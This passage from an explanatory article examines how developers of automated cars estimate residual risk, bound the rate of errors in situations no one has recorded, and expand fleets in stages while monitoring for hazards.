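Developers often replay old recordings through new software, which can avoid the need for a new test drive if the sensors are the same. A different camera or mounting position requires new recordings, and old ones gradually become less useful as traffic changes. For scenario tests, Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage. They expect some test driving to remain necessary even if these tests improve, because developers need driving data to check the coverage.

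Developers may end up doing much less test driving than the mileage formula requires. A draft ISO specification suggests about as much real-world testing for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a human as for current driver-assistance systems. Human drivers catch many of an assistance system's failures, so the same test distance would be weaker evidence that the more automated car is safe.

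### Putting a number on the unknown

The supported part of the residual risk can come from thousands of test results, but the unseen part, 0.0012 in the first example, depends on q and h_u, which are partly guesses about situations no one has recorded. Both parts look equally precise. A critic could reasonably call their sum misleading, because managers and regulators may remember the number and forget how it was estimated.

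According to *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV*, a 2021 blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, a program can calculate the risk from known problems if the developers know how often the relevant conditions occur, but people have to use their judgement for the rest. Foretellix proposes testing until new bugs become rare, estimating the total harm that the bugs found in the last two weeks would have caused, and multiplying that total by a safety factor.

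Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, shows how far off this estimate can be. Suppose a team tests for a billion miles over 50 weeks and finds 1,000 kinds, about 40 of them in the last two weeks. Together those 40 would occur once per 2.5 billion miles, but the undiscovered kinds together would occur once per 1.01 million miles, so the safety factor would have to be almost 2,500. A strict rule could still have prevented the release, because the team would have been finding new kinds at nearly the same rate throughout.

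Op den Camp and colleagues defend residual risk as a measure for release, because the public and the authorities understand it and can compare it with crash statistics. They concede that nobody has a complete overview of the situations a system will meet in its lifetime. Still, refusing to estimate the unknown part doesn't remove it from the decision. Suppose a company accepts one hazardous error per 1,000 encounters. With the earlier numbers, supported encounters use up 0.000097 of this, which leaves 0.000903 for unseen ones. If 3% of encounters are unseen and the monitor misses 20% of them, then releasing the system implies that

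h_u ≤ 0.000903 / (0.03 × 0.2) = 15%.

Anyone who approves the release accepts this claim, even if no one has written it down. The 15% limit is more useful than a single estimate of the total because it gives reviewers something specific to challenge. They could withhold known kinds of situation from training and check whether the system stays below 15% on those the monitor accepts. Failing this test would be strong evidence against release, while passing would be weaker evidence for it, because somebody had already thought of the situations tested.

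### Releasing in stages

All these calculations become easier if the developer only has to justify releasing a small fleet at first. Suppose a system has an unknown weakness that causes one hazardous error per 20,000 miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. A fleet of 20 cars would make such an error about once a week, and a fleet of 2,000 would make 15 a day. If the developer takes one day to notice the first error and stop the cars, the small fleet would make an average of 0.15 further errors, and the large fleet would make 15.

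The developer can also use the mileage formula to decide how fast to expand. After d miles without a hazardous error, the error rate is below about 3/d per mile with 95% confidence. If the developer wants to expect no more than one error in the next stage even at that upper limit, the stage can be d/3 miles long. Starting from 300,000 miles, the total then grows by a third with each stage and passes 275 million after 24 stages. If the developer accepts ten expected errors per stage, it needs only five stages. Statistics alone cannot determine which plan to choose, because the choice depends on how much risk other road users should bear while the developer learns.

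Before the first stage, the developer needs an upper limit on the harm a small fleet could do, and good reason to believe that the company will notice problems and can stop the cars quickly. BMW's framework includes such monitoring. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may have overlooked hazard scenarios, and that the frequency of known ones may change, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In their example, a team works around the clock to analyse every automatic safety stop in the fleet, and the company shuts the system down in areas where these stops cluster unexpectedly.

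Safety stops reveal only the problems the car detects. If the car passes within centimetres of a pedestrian it never detected, its log may look normal. The company therefore also needs evidence from outside the perception system, such as complaints, police reports or a later review of the raw recordings by people or a different detector.

Some hazards do not show up in a small first stage. A fleet launched in February will not encounter autumn leaves for months. In the San Francisco power cut, 20 cars would probably not have sent enough confirmation requests to cause delays. A good record from the previous stage provides no evidence about hazards that depend on the season or the size of the fleet, so the developer has to look for them before each expansion, through simulation or stress tests.
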